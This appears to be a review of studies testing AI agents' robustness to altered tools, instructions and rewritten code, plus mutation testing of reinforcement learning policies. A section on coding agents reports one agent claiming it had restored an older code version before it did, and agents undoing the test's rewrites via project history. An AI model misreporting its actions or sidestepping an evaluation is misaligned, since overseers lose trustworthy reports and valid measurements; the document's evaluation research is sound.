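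The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, and Pro lost 4% of its APEX-Agents score while Flash, which had the higher original score, lost 47%. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on APEX-Agents, with a loss of 2.5%, but its original score was 40, compared with 68 for its predecessor. A developer who wants to know how a particular agent will cope has to test that agent, preferably on the tasks it will do.

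An agent that still succeeds on an altered task may take much longer to do so, which success rates alone don't show. For Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs on altered tasks used 73% more tokens on average than successful runs on the originals. The median hardly changed, so most runs used about as many tokens as before and a few used far more, typically because the agent got stuck in a loop.

### False tool descriptions

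The finding that false tool descriptions do more harm than missing tools comes from one model, Hunyuan-3-High, and 67 changes to its tools. The evidence is limited because the percentages represent few tasks.

| Change to the tools | Tests | Loss in points | Net successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False description | 19 | 21.1 | 4 |
| Missing option | 6 | 16.7 | 1 |
| Added tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 | 1 |
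| Missing tool | 19 | 5.3 | 1 |

Chance could easily produce a difference of four lost successes to one. Still, Xu and colleagues plausibly argue that a false description does more harm because the agent gets no error to warn it. Successful runs with a false description also used nearly 100,000 more tokens on average than the originals, by far the largest increase of the four groups. A larger test, with the same tasks in every group, would be needed to show whether the effect is real.

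### Thirty failures

Xu and colleagues read the full trajectories of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong, and in two it expressed a passing doubt. In the last, it stated the problem clearly, concluded that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user. It never raised the possibility that somebody had altered its instructions or tools. The most common error, in 13 runs, was accepting a wrong value and using it in all the later steps.

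One task asked how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct formula is (X − Y) × Z, where X is the multiple of earnings at which the market values the buyer, Y is the multiple it pays for the target and Z is the target's earnings. The correct answer was

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars.

The researchers deleted X from the plan in the earlier conversation, but the figure 17.1 still appeared twice in the slides the agent could open. The agent searched the slides only for the target's earnings, then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097, which is the price of the acquisition rather than the value it adds. The request included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which the agent dismissed as irrelevant.

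On Toolathlon, the alterations probably caused most of Flash's failures on altered versions of tasks it had originally solved. Flash solved seven original tasks and failed 20 of their 84 altered versions. Its 64 successes on the rest account for its whole score of 21% across all 300 altered versions, so it solved practically none of the 216 altered versions of tasks it had originally failed. If its results varied much from run to run, it should have solved a few of those by luck.

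The audit explains much less of the drop on APEX-Agents. The score fell from 88 to 47 over 300 altered runs, which is equivalent to losing full marks on 123 of them, and the audit covers ten. Most of the loss must have come from other runs, perhaps those whose answers earned only partial credit.

The audit also can't show how often agents notice a problem in general, because it covers only failed runs. It excludes any run in which an agent spotted a false tool description, worked around it and finished the task. A model may also have doubts that it doesn't write down. The 30 runs do establish that this agent could go badly wrong without leaving any sign in its trajectory that a human supervisor might notice.

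### Rewording without tools

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven open models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions. One version was the unchanged problem. Six others paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, or presented it as an academic or a business problem. The eighth added a contrast with a different scenario, which the researchers themselves say doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

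Despite its title, this paper tests models rather than agents. Each model wrote a single answer, without tools or an environment that could respond. The results are relevant to agents only in that an agent's model must understand its instructions before it acts.

The score was the similarity between each answer and a reference solution, after a small language model had converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It didn't measure correctness either, since a correct solution by another method can score lower than one that follows the reference closely but ends with the wrong number. The researchers counted an answer as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score for the unchanged problem.

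By this measure, Qwen3-30B was the most stable model, at 79.6%, and gpt-oss-20b the least stable, at 27.0%. These percentages are consistent with 152 comparisons per model, or 19 problems times all eight versions. If that is the count, an eighth of the comparisons are between the unchanged problem and itself, which are stable by definition.

de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones. Their own figures support this only for Qwen3, where the smaller model was stable in 79.6% of comparisons and the larger in 69.7%. In the other two families with two sizes, the larger model was stable more often: 67.1% against 50.7% for Hermes, and 64.5% against 27.0% for gpt-oss. For Hermes, though, the larger model's average change in score was also larger, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

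The models answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the changes in score include variation between runs. A 1,024-token limit may also have cut some answers short, particularly from models that reason at length before answering.

The added contrast lowered every model's average score, by between 0.09 and 0.45. An answer that sensibly discusses the added scenario will resemble the reference less, even if its conclusion is right, so this result is less clear than it looks. The academic and business settings made almost no difference to most models.

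### Why the studies disagree

The three studies of agents are easier to compare if all their results are converted into the share of original success that agents kept.

| Study and tasks | Change | Share kept | Does the same outcome still count as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rewording at level 0.2 | 91% | Yes, by design |
| Rabanser and colleagues, GAIA | Tool faults | 97% | Yes |
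| | New formats | 98% | Yes |
| | Paraphrases with typos and slang | 82% | Intended, but details may be lost |
| Rabanser and colleagues, airline | Tool faults | 97% | Yes |
| | New formats | 92% | Yes |
| | Paraphrases with typos and slang | 90% | Intended, but details may be lost |
| Xu and colleagues, APEX-Agents | All twelve kinds | 78% | Yes, but the agent may have to ask or check first |
| Xu and colleagues, Toolathlon | All twelve kinds | 74% | Yes, but the agent may have to ask or check first |

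Tool faults hurt Gupta's agents more than most of the agents in the Princeton study, but Gupta's agents also met many more of them. At Gupta's fault rate of 17.5%, an agent that makes five tool calls per run meets at least one fault in 62% of its runs. At the 2% rate that apparently remained after the Princeton software's own retries, the figure is about 10%. The Princeton result is good evidence that agents can cope with an occasional error, but it provides little evidence about how they cope when a service fails every few minutes.

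The studies also differ in how they changed the tools. In the Princeton study, the new parameter names were accurate, so an agent that read the definitions carefully had everything it needed. A false description misleads even an agent that reads carefully. The findings that agents adapt well to accurate changes and badly to false ones are therefore consistent.

Changes to the request vary just as much. A paraphrase gives the agent the same information in other words. When Xu and colleagues deleted a fact, the agent could not recover it from the request, however well it understood the rest, and had to find it elsewhere or ask. An agent could handle every paraphrase and still be unable to do this. This probably explains why missing information hurt performance so much on Toolathlon, and why that result shouldn't count as evidence of sensitivity to wording.

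Results also depend on the tasks. The same style of paraphrase reduced agents' success rates by a relative 18% on GAIA and 10% on the airline tasks, and Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ten models' rankings on their two benchmarks. No two of these studies ran the same agent on the same tasks, so differences in the models and scaffolds could explain some of the remaining gaps. A fairer comparison would run one agent on one set of tasks and test each task separately with an accurate new name, a false description and a missing fact, with enough runs to distinguish the three losses.

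## Testing coding agents on rewritten code

A coding agent works on a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. In a typical evaluation, the agent gets a bug report and the repository as it stood before the developers fixed the bug. It has to write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the bug. The grader then runs tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 500 tasks from popular Python projects.

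To test robustness, the tester rewrites the repository so that it behaves exactly as before, bug included, and keeps the same tests. Suppose an airline's program should charge for checked bags that weigh more than 23 kg, but a customer reports an "overweight fee" for a bag of exactly 23 kg. The original code is:

```python
def bag_fee(bags):
    total = 0
    for bag in bags:
        if bag.weight >= 23 and bag.checked:
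            total += 40
    return total
```

The rewritten version is:

```python
def bag_fee(bags):
    total = 0
    for bag in bags:
        label = "overweight fee"
        if 23 <= bag.weight:
            if bag.checked:
                total += 40
    return total
```

The tester has split the condition in two, swapped the sides of the comparison and added a string that nothing uses. Both versions charge the same fee for any list of bags, and deleting one equals sign fixes either one. The unused string is a decoy for agents that search the project for the phrase in the bug report. If the tester plants it in other files too, that search will return a lot of irrelevant code.

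### Drawing rewrites at random

Mahmud and colleagues used this design to test eight agents. They built VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for describing how to randomly sample rewritten versions of a repository. It has 14 kinds of rewrite.

| Part of the code | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Swap the "if" and "else" branches and negate the condition; split "if A and B" into two nested conditions; swap the sides of a comparison; put "not not" in front of a condition |
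| Loops | Rewrite a "for" loop with an explicit iterator; write out one pass of a "while" loop separately |
| Values and names | Swap the sides of an addition or similar operation; rename a local variable; split a string into two joined parts |
| Wrappers | Put a block inside a condition that is always true; put a block inside an error handler that passes every error on |
| Dead code | Insert a block that never runs; store a string from the bug report in a variable that nothing reads; add an unused method named after a term in the bug report |

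For each version, the VDL program picks three of the 14 kinds of rewrite. For each kind, it draws a number p between 0 and 1. It applies the rewrite to every file that the reference fix edits, and to each other source file with probability p. Within a file, it rewrites 70% of the eligible places. Some versions therefore differ from the original only near the bug, and others differ throughout the project.

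The two decoys that use terms from the bug report have stricter limits. The model under test lists the terms, and the program plants up to five of them, each in at most about ten files. In about 40% of versions, the three kinds picked include at least one of these two decoys. None of these choices depends on how the agent performs, so a search for the most harmful rewrites could only lower its performance further.

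The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Eight agents combined two scaffolds with four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching and editing and can pass work to subagents. Each agent ran on both benchmarks, which makes 16 configurations. Each agent ran 20 times on every original task and once on each of 20 rewritten versions of it, for a total of 54 × 40 × 8 = 17,280 runs.

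### Small losses and higher costs

Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in six configurations, compared with about one expected by chance alone. The average loss was about two percentage points.

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Original success | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.25 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.65 |
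| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.88 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.65 |

The models ranked differently with different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models with mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) and the most with OpenCode (5.2 points). Opus with mini-SWE-agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro, the largest loss in the study. With OpenCode, it lost the least of the four on SWE-bench Pro. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase. They may be right, but each loss is uncertain by a few points in either direction, so the rankings would differ somewhat even if all four models were equally robust.

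Three tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point loss. One of them comes from Element, a chat program written mostly in TypeScript. VDL rewrites only Python, so it is very unlikely to have changed the code the agent had to repair, and chance is a plausible explanation for that task's result. Results for single tasks are generally unreliable in this study. Of the 432 pairings of a task with an agent, only 14 showed a change whose own interval excluded zero, which is no more than chance would produce. On one task, MiniMax in OpenCode succeeded 55 points more often after the rewriting. The evidence for a small average loss is fairly good, but the results don't show which tasks are fragile.

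Even the average depends on approximate intervals. The researchers calculate that a method guaranteed to work for any sample size would have a margin of seven to eight points, more than the largest loss they found. The tasks from SWE-bench Pro also have problems. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an audit repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, partly because correctness could be graded wrongly. Frontier systems now solve almost all the tasks in the new version, so the four models are no longer a good guide to the best agents.

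Rewriting the code raised costs more consistently than it lowered success. Among runs that solved the task, token costs rose in all eight configurations on SWE-bench Verified, by as much as 23%, while steps rose by at most 9.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose for all four OpenCode agents but hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent. The extra cost comes largely from agents reading more text at each step, which is partly unavoidable because most rewrites make the files longer. Opus with mini-SWE-agent was an exception on SWE-bench Verified. It took 20% fewer steps but wrote about twice as much in each, and its total cost rose 4%.

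### Agents that undid the rewriting

Mahmud and colleagues also closely read 20 trajectories. They chose these for features such as large losses or high cost, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

In one run, MiniMax looked through a project's history, saw that the latest commit (a saved set of changes) had introduced the odd code, and restored the previous version before fixing the bug. In another project, Qwen decided to do the same and reported several times that it had done so before it actually did. Such runs test the agent on the original code, so they pull the measured loss toward zero. The researchers had seen this often in early trials, which is why they limited the number of decoys. The behavior is partly a product of the test, because most real projects don't have a cleaner version one commit back. A tester could prevent it by removing the earlier version from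 the history the agent can see.

Other agents were misled or did unnecessary work. Several decoy strings misled Opus when it searched for a term from a bug report. In another project, its patch also simplified some of the rewritten conditions, which made the patch longer and more likely to break something. Kimi's patch failed a test that happened to run code containing a split string. Kimi blamed the split string, concluded that its own edit was fine and submitted an incorrect patch.

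### Renaming a whole project

VDL renames only local variables, and only where this is clearly safe. SchrodingerRepo, the system in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), rewrites much more. It has four levels, which testers can use separately or together. Level 1 rewords the bug report. Level 2 replaces the names of the project's own files, classes and functions. Level 3 changes the order of definitions within a file. Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug in a different form. Levels 3 and 4 apply only to code that the reference fix touches.

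Level 2 uses a translator between the agent and the repository to change the names the agent sees, without renaming anything on disk. For example, the QuerySet class in Django, a web framework, appears to the agent as LedgerSuite. When the agent runs a command that uses the new name, the translator puts the old one back. The same part of a name always gets the same replacement, and names from Python or outside libraries don't change.

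The researchers ran three models with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results over three rewritten versions of each task. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original success | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1: bug report reworded | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Level 2: names replaced | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
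| Level 3: definitions reordered | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Level 4: code near the bug rewritten | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four levels | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. It ran only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of having leaked into the models' training data, so its loss isn't comparable with the others. Levels 3 and 4 lowered the other models' scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, about as much as VDL's rewrites did, and new names caused most of the losses.

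With all four levels applied, the agents took 62–116% more actions. For the two models with a published breakdown, more than 80% of the extra actions were for finding and reading code rather than editing or testing it. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions to fix the original and 217 to produce the same patch for the rewritten version. Agents had to stop after 250 actions, so some of the failed runs may have been heading toward a correct fix when they reached the limit.

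The extra exploration seems to help, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash explored the most and had the smallest relative drop in success. The same pattern appeared when the agents answered 144 questions about three other projects. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek took 43% more actions and its score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4.

### Memory or fragility

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to memory. Django's code, bug reports and fixes are all public, so a model may have seen them in training and know which file to edit without searching. Renaming everything removes that advantage. The rival explanation is that agents are fragile and depend on familiar names and layouts even in code they have never seen.

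A company that wants an agent to work on its private code needs to know which explanation is right. If the agent was relying on memory, its score on the original benchmark is too high, and its score on the rewritten version better predicts how it will do on the company's code. If the agent is fragile, the company should also expect worse results wherever its code is oddly named or organized.

Models have memorized some of this benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave each model a task's identifier and a few facts from the bug report, without access to the code. In more than 65% of tasks, the model produced specific information it had not been given, and in more than 18% its output included details of the patch or the tests. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) cites evidence that models reproduce verbatim 35% of the five-token sequences in reference patches. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI no longer reports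 results on SWE-bench Verified because of such contamination, and Anthropic has excluded tasks that show signs of memorization.

Some of this apparent memory is good guessing, though. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's tasks, but also up to 53% of the time on tasks from outside it. Memory also varies between benchmarks. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a collection of bugs in distributed systems, GPT-5.4 could not name any correct files from the issue number alone. Some agents in that study searched for the later commits that fixed the bugs, which would raise scores as memory does.

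The best evidence that memory matters in SchrodingerRepo comes from newer tasks. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release, so it couldn't have seen the fixes. It solved 17.27% of them with both the original and the rewritten code, though it took 8% more actions and read 22% more text when the code was rewritten. If rewriting simply made tasks harder, the success rate should have fallen here too.

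However, this result comes from one model, which solved the equivalent of only 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's success rate fell by 24% relative to the original. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide. The newer tasks were also much harder and came from a different set of projects.

The new names may also have been less descriptive. A programmer who had never heard of Django would probably learn more from "QuerySet" than from "LedgerSuite", since the class represents a set of results from a database query. Replacing the name removes a useful description as well as a familiar name, and a drop in performance from losing the description would occur in private code too.

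A model can also be familiar with a project without having memorized the fix. If it was trained on Django's code, it can tell roughly where everything is even when the bug is new, as an experienced Django developer can. Consistent with this, the rise in effort on the newer tasks was larger in well-known, long-established projects. This familiarity is a useful skill when the agent works on Django, but it won't help with a company's private code.

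A better test would use old and new bugs from the same projects and calculate

effect of remembering the fixes = loss on old bugs − loss on new bugs.

It would separate memory of the fixes from the other two explanations if the new names were as informative as the originals and there were enough tasks to detect a difference of a few points. On the present evidence, memory probably explains part of the loss from renaming, but how much is unknown.

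### Renaming that keeps the meaning

If meaningless names are part of the problem, an agent should do better when the new names suit the code. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes close to testing this. A language model proposed new names for classes, methods and variables based on their context, and a tool applied them consistently, about 900 per task. A second version of the code also changed the control flow, for example by turning "for" loops into "while" loops, and a third also reordered the methods within each class.

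The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5.1-codex. They worked on 25 tasks from two Java projects, with ten runs of each version. Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the rewritten versions, while Codex's score changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. A separate rank-based test did show that Claude Code performed better with all the changes than with none. Drăgoi tentatively attributes this to the agent reading more of the code.

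The thesis also tested whether each task's scores stayed within 2.5 points of the original, because a non-significant result doesn't establish that an agent is robust. They did for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and the results for the remaining tasks were inconclusive. When Codex repeated an unchanged task, its score varied by 10.6 points on average (one standard deviation), far more than any effect of the rewriting. Token use varied even more. Ten runs of Codex on one fully rewritten task all got the same score but used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens.

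The score is a weakness because it could hide a real drop in the number of bugs fixed. It was the share of tests that passed, and most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, many of which checked behavior that already worked. If a task has 200 tests and only four concern the bug, an agent whose patch compiles but leaves the bug in place scores 98%, within 2.5 points of a perfect repair. The renaming also covered only the files in the reference fix and those closely connected to it, so the agents could still read plenty of original code.

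Drăgoi suggests that agents are more robust than models that answer in one go, because they can run the code and correct their mistakes. In earlier work on program repair cited in the thesis, similar rewriting lowered the success of seven such models by 4.1% to 16.0%. The idea is plausible, but the comparison involves different models and tasks. The agents in the VDL study could also run code, and most still did slightly worse on rewritten code.

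### Changes copied from real commits

"Not not" conditions and unused strings are rare in code that people write. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2026) instead examines changes that developers actually make. The agent had to find a known security flaw in a C or C++ project and supply an input that triggers it. The researchers first noticed that an agent could succeed on one version of a project and fail on the next, although both contained the same flaw and behaved the same. In one case, the only change was to move a few lines into a helper function.

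They then collected about 2,000 C and C++ commits, had a language model describe the changes in general terms, and grouped the descriptions into 48 kinds of change. The 21 most common include moving repeated code into a shared function, replacing a chain of conditions with a lookup table, and checking a function's return value. A coding agent applied each kind to the test projects without knowing where the flaw was. For comparison, the researchers used six synthetic rewrites from earlier studies, such as renaming, removing comments, and adding dead code.

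| | Original code | Synthetic rewrites | Changes from real commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 63.3% | 45.0% | 36.8% |
| Average of nine agents | 32.8% | 26.9% | 19.1% |

All nine agents did worse with the changes from real commits than with the synthetic ones. But the synthetic average depends on which rewrites it includes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.3% when comments were removed but 30.0% with renaming alone, which is below its average for the real changes. Names had an unusually large effect in this study too, and the researchers found that names chosen by a language model hurt performance more than names produced by a fixed rule because they were more misleading. By contrast, *AgentXploit* (2026) reports that renaming, removing comments and moving files lowered another flaw-finding agent's score by only 3.4 points in 60 pairs of runs.

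Even with four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did about 20 points worse on the changed code than on the original. In a sample of its failures, it ran out of budget in only 20% of cases and submitted a wrong answer in the other 80%. Failed runs also produced less text on average than successful ones. In SchrodingerRepo, by contrast, agents put much more effort into unfamiliar code.

The choice of tasks makes the size of the loss uncertain. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had already solved within 20 minutes. They then reran the originals to get a fresh baseline, which avoids the false loss that would come from counting the selection runs. But if success varies between versions of a project, keeping only solved tasks still favors original versions that happen to suit the agent. Almost any edit would then tend to lower its success rate, and rerunning the originals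 can't correct this because their advantage is real. This bias would also explain why some opposite changes both did harm, such as moving code into shared functions and moving it back.

The researchers checked this with eight randomly chosen tasks that had not gone through the filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, so the filter can't explain most of the loss. However, the samples are small. The main results appear to come from about ten tasks with three runs each (63.3% is 19 of 30), and the agent oddly did slightly better on the random tasks than on those it was known to solve. The published significance tests use the nine agents as the sample, so they support the claim that other agents would also do worse on these projects, but not that the same would happen on other projects.

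Some of the changes may also have made the task itself harder, because several of the 21 kinds add safety checks. The researchers confirmed that one known input still triggered each flaw, but an added check could block other inputs that used to trigger it. They inspected 63 changes by hand and judged 58 equivalent to the original. The other five changed how the program handles missing values.

The instructions also barred the agents from building or running the project, so they could only read the code. A developer's agent can usually run the code, so it might recover from some of these mistakes. The 26.5-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of how ordinary refactoring would affect an agent that fixes bugs.

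### Requests that leave things out

The instructions people give coding agents can also differ from those in benchmarks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 requests that people had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to be like the real requests. All seven models they tested did worse on the rewritten tasks, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and 6.4 on average. Scores fell more for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

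These requests differ from the originals in information as well as wording, so the 6.4 points don't measure sensitivity to wording. Kim and colleagues separated the two effects for four of the models. When they rewrote the bug report in a casual style without leaving anything out, the average change was zero for bug fixes and a loss of 1.8 points for features, and no model's change was significant. This agrees with level 1 of SchrodingerRepo, where rewording the bug report made almost no difference.

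They then removed one kind of information at a time. Removing reproduction steps, details of the user's system and other background lowered performance by 1.8 points in total. Removing the description of the desired behavior lowered it by another 8.0 points. For new features, the most useful extra information was the reason for the request, which raised performance by 3.4 points on average.

The airline example shows why a request needs to state the desired behavior. "The program charges an overweight fee for a 23 kg bag" describes the current behavior but not the desired one. The developers might want such bags to travel free, or they might want to keep the charge under a different name. An agent that guesses wrong fails the tests, even though its patch is a reasonable response to the request. In the benchmark, the agent receives only one message and cannot ask the user for clarification.

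## Testing learned controllers and robots

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is a neural network, called a policy, that takes in the state of its surroundings and returns an action. Unlike a coding agent, it has no prompt or scaffold that a tester can read and edit. During training, the policy tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top, and earns a point for each time step the pole stays up.

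No single weight in a learned policy corresponds to a rule such as "confirm before paying", so a tester can't edit a rule directly. The tester can instead plant a mistake in the training program and train a new policy with it, alter what the trained policy observes, or start the policy in a different state, such as with the pole already leaning in a pole-balancing task.

### Mutating the training program

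In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) built RLMutation, a tool with 11 mutation operators drawn largely from catalogs of developers' mistakes. One operator adds noise to the rewards, and another stops the program from recording the state that ends an attempt. They applied the operators to CartPole and to LunarLander, in which the policy lands a spacecraft, using three training algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN).

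An ordinary mutant differs from the original program only where the tester changed it, but two policies trained by the same program also differ, because training starts from random weights and explores at random. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 policies with each unmutated program. On LunarLander, the DQN policies scored 155 on average, with a standard deviation of 84. If such scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen policy will score less than 90% of another's score about 45% of the time. Comparing one original policy with one mutant is therefore almost useless for detecting a mutation's effect, so the researchers also trained 20 mutants for each mutation operator.

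The tester then needs a rule for when 20 mutants differ enough from 20 originals to count as killed. The researchers compared three:

- Under the ratio rule, at least 80% of the mutants must score below 90% of the original they are paired with.
- Under the reward test, the two groups' scores must differ significantly and by at least half a standard deviation.
- Under the distance test, the mutants' scores must be further from the originals' than the originals' are from one another. The test repeatedly draws ten policies from each group to measure this.

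Of 68 combinations of mutant, task and algorithm, the ratio rule killed 44, the reward test 49 and the distance test 57. A test with fewer kills overall sometimes killed combinations that a test with more kills missed.

| Mutant | Pairs below 90% | Ratio rule | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rewards (CartPole, A2C) | 25% | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Different activation function (LunarLander, DQN) | 80% | Killed | Survives | Killed |
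| Final state not recorded (CartPole, PPO) | 5% | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Noisy rewards (LunarLander, DQN) | 60% | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Tambon and colleagues favor the distance test because it kills more mutants, but that doesn't necessarily make it better. The third mutant in the table scored below 90% of the original in only one pair of 20. The original PPO policies all reached the maximum score on CartPole, so the distance between them was zero and a very small difference was enough to kill a mutant. The repeated draws also come from the same 20 policies, so they aren't independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. A tester could check any of these rules by applying it to two groups of unmutated policies, where every kill would be a false alarm.

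The study also tested combinations of two mutations. Under the distance test, 16 of the 23 double mutants were harder to kill than their components, meaning that fewer test environments killed the double mutant than killed at least one of its components. For each of the 16, some environment killed both the double mutant and at least one component, which is consistent with the coupling effect, but each comparison used at most nine environments.

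### muPRL and its eight operators

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that developers make when they use an existing reinforcement learning library rather than write their own. They examined 2,787 posts and code changes, derived 15 mutation operators and implemented eight. Each of the eight shortens training, delays the start of learning, or changes one of six settings, such as the weight given to future rewards or the amount of exploration.

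For a learned policy, a test is a starting state, and a test suite is a set or generator of them. The researchers trained ten pairs of policies, each an original and a mutant that shared the same random seed. They ran both policies in each pair on the suite and used Fisher's exact test to compare their successes and failures. If the original succeeds from 45 of 50 starting states, the suite kills the paired mutant only if the mutant succeeds from 36 or fewer. The suite kills the mutation as a whole if it kills the mutant in at least half of the pairs, leaving out those in which the mutant did better.

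Leaving out the pairs in which the mutant does better is risky. Suppose a mutation has no effect on average, but training is so erratic that nearly every pair shows a significant difference. The mutant does better in about half of the pairs, which are left out, and nearly all the remaining pairs count as kills.

Thomas and colleagues discarded mutants that behaved like the original even on its own training states, because these were probably equivalent to it. They also discarded mutants that failed more than 90% of the training states the original could handle, because these were too easy to detect. They used the rest to compare a weak test suite with a strong one. The weak suite was the 50 out of 200 random starting states that the original handled most comfortably. For the strong suite, they used a neural network trained to predict failures to select 100 difficult states. The table shows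 the average mutation scores. The tasks not yet described are parking a car and controlling a simulated human body.

| Task and algorithm | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 31% | 77% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% |

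The weak and strong suites differed most clearly on the operator that shortens training. Outside CartPole, the weak suite killed none of the undertrained policies, while the strong suite killed 67–80% of them on LunarLander and in Parking with SAC. Changing the entropy setting, which encourages exploration, had no detectable effect on CartPole, but on LunarLander the strong suite killed 78% of these mutants and the weak suite 10%. An operator can therefore produce only equivalent mutants on one task and useful ones on another.

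These gaps overstate how much better the strong suite is. It had twice as many tests, so it could detect smaller differences. With 100 tests, a fall in success from 90% to about 78% is significant, but with 50 tests, success has to fall to 72%. The researchers also trained a separate failure predictor for each mutant, so the strong suite was tailored to the faults it had to find. A developer has to write tests before knowing what the faults are.

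Both suites killed 82–100% of RLMutation's mutants, so those mutants couldn't be used to distinguish a weak suite from a strong one. But part of muPRL's advantage comes from how Thomas and colleagues selected the mutants. They removed trivial mutants from their own set and kept the mildest version of each that could be killed using the training states, whereas they used all of RLMutation's killable mutants.

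Training ten policies for every mutant takes a lot of computation. *MuFF* (2025) alters the weights of trained networks and produces mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime, a tool that retrains the network for each one. But MuFF wasn't designed for reinforcement learning, and an altered weight is a less realistic fault than a badly chosen setting.

### Searching for failures in recorded episodes

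*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which searches for failures of the trained policy without changing the training program. STARLA uses a genetic algorithm to generate new episodes, the policy's counterpart to trajectories, from the episodes most likely to fail.

STARLA first records episodes from random starting states. It ranks them by low reward, by how close the policy came to choosing other actions, and by a predicted probability of failure. It then cuts two episodes at similar states and swaps their endings. To decide whether states s₁ and s₂ are similar, it uses the policy's own estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for each action a. The states match if

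⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a,

where d sets how coarse the match is and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 0.5, a state with estimates of 10.1 for left and 9.7 for right matches one with 10.3 and 9.9. STARLA occasionally also alters a single state, for example by nudging the pole's angle, and runs the policy from there.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested one policy on Cart-Pole, where failure meant the cart ran off the track, and one on Mountain Car, where failure meant the car went past the left edge of a valley. They ran the search 20 times on each and compared it with random testing.

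| Task and episodes allowed | STARLA | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, 5,441 | 2,367 failures | 1,789 failures |
| Mountain Car, 2,948 | 466 failures | 390 failures |

STARLA found 32% more failures on Cart-Pole and 19% more on Mountain Car. If the random episodes it starts from also count toward the limit, the advantage falls to 25% and 11%.

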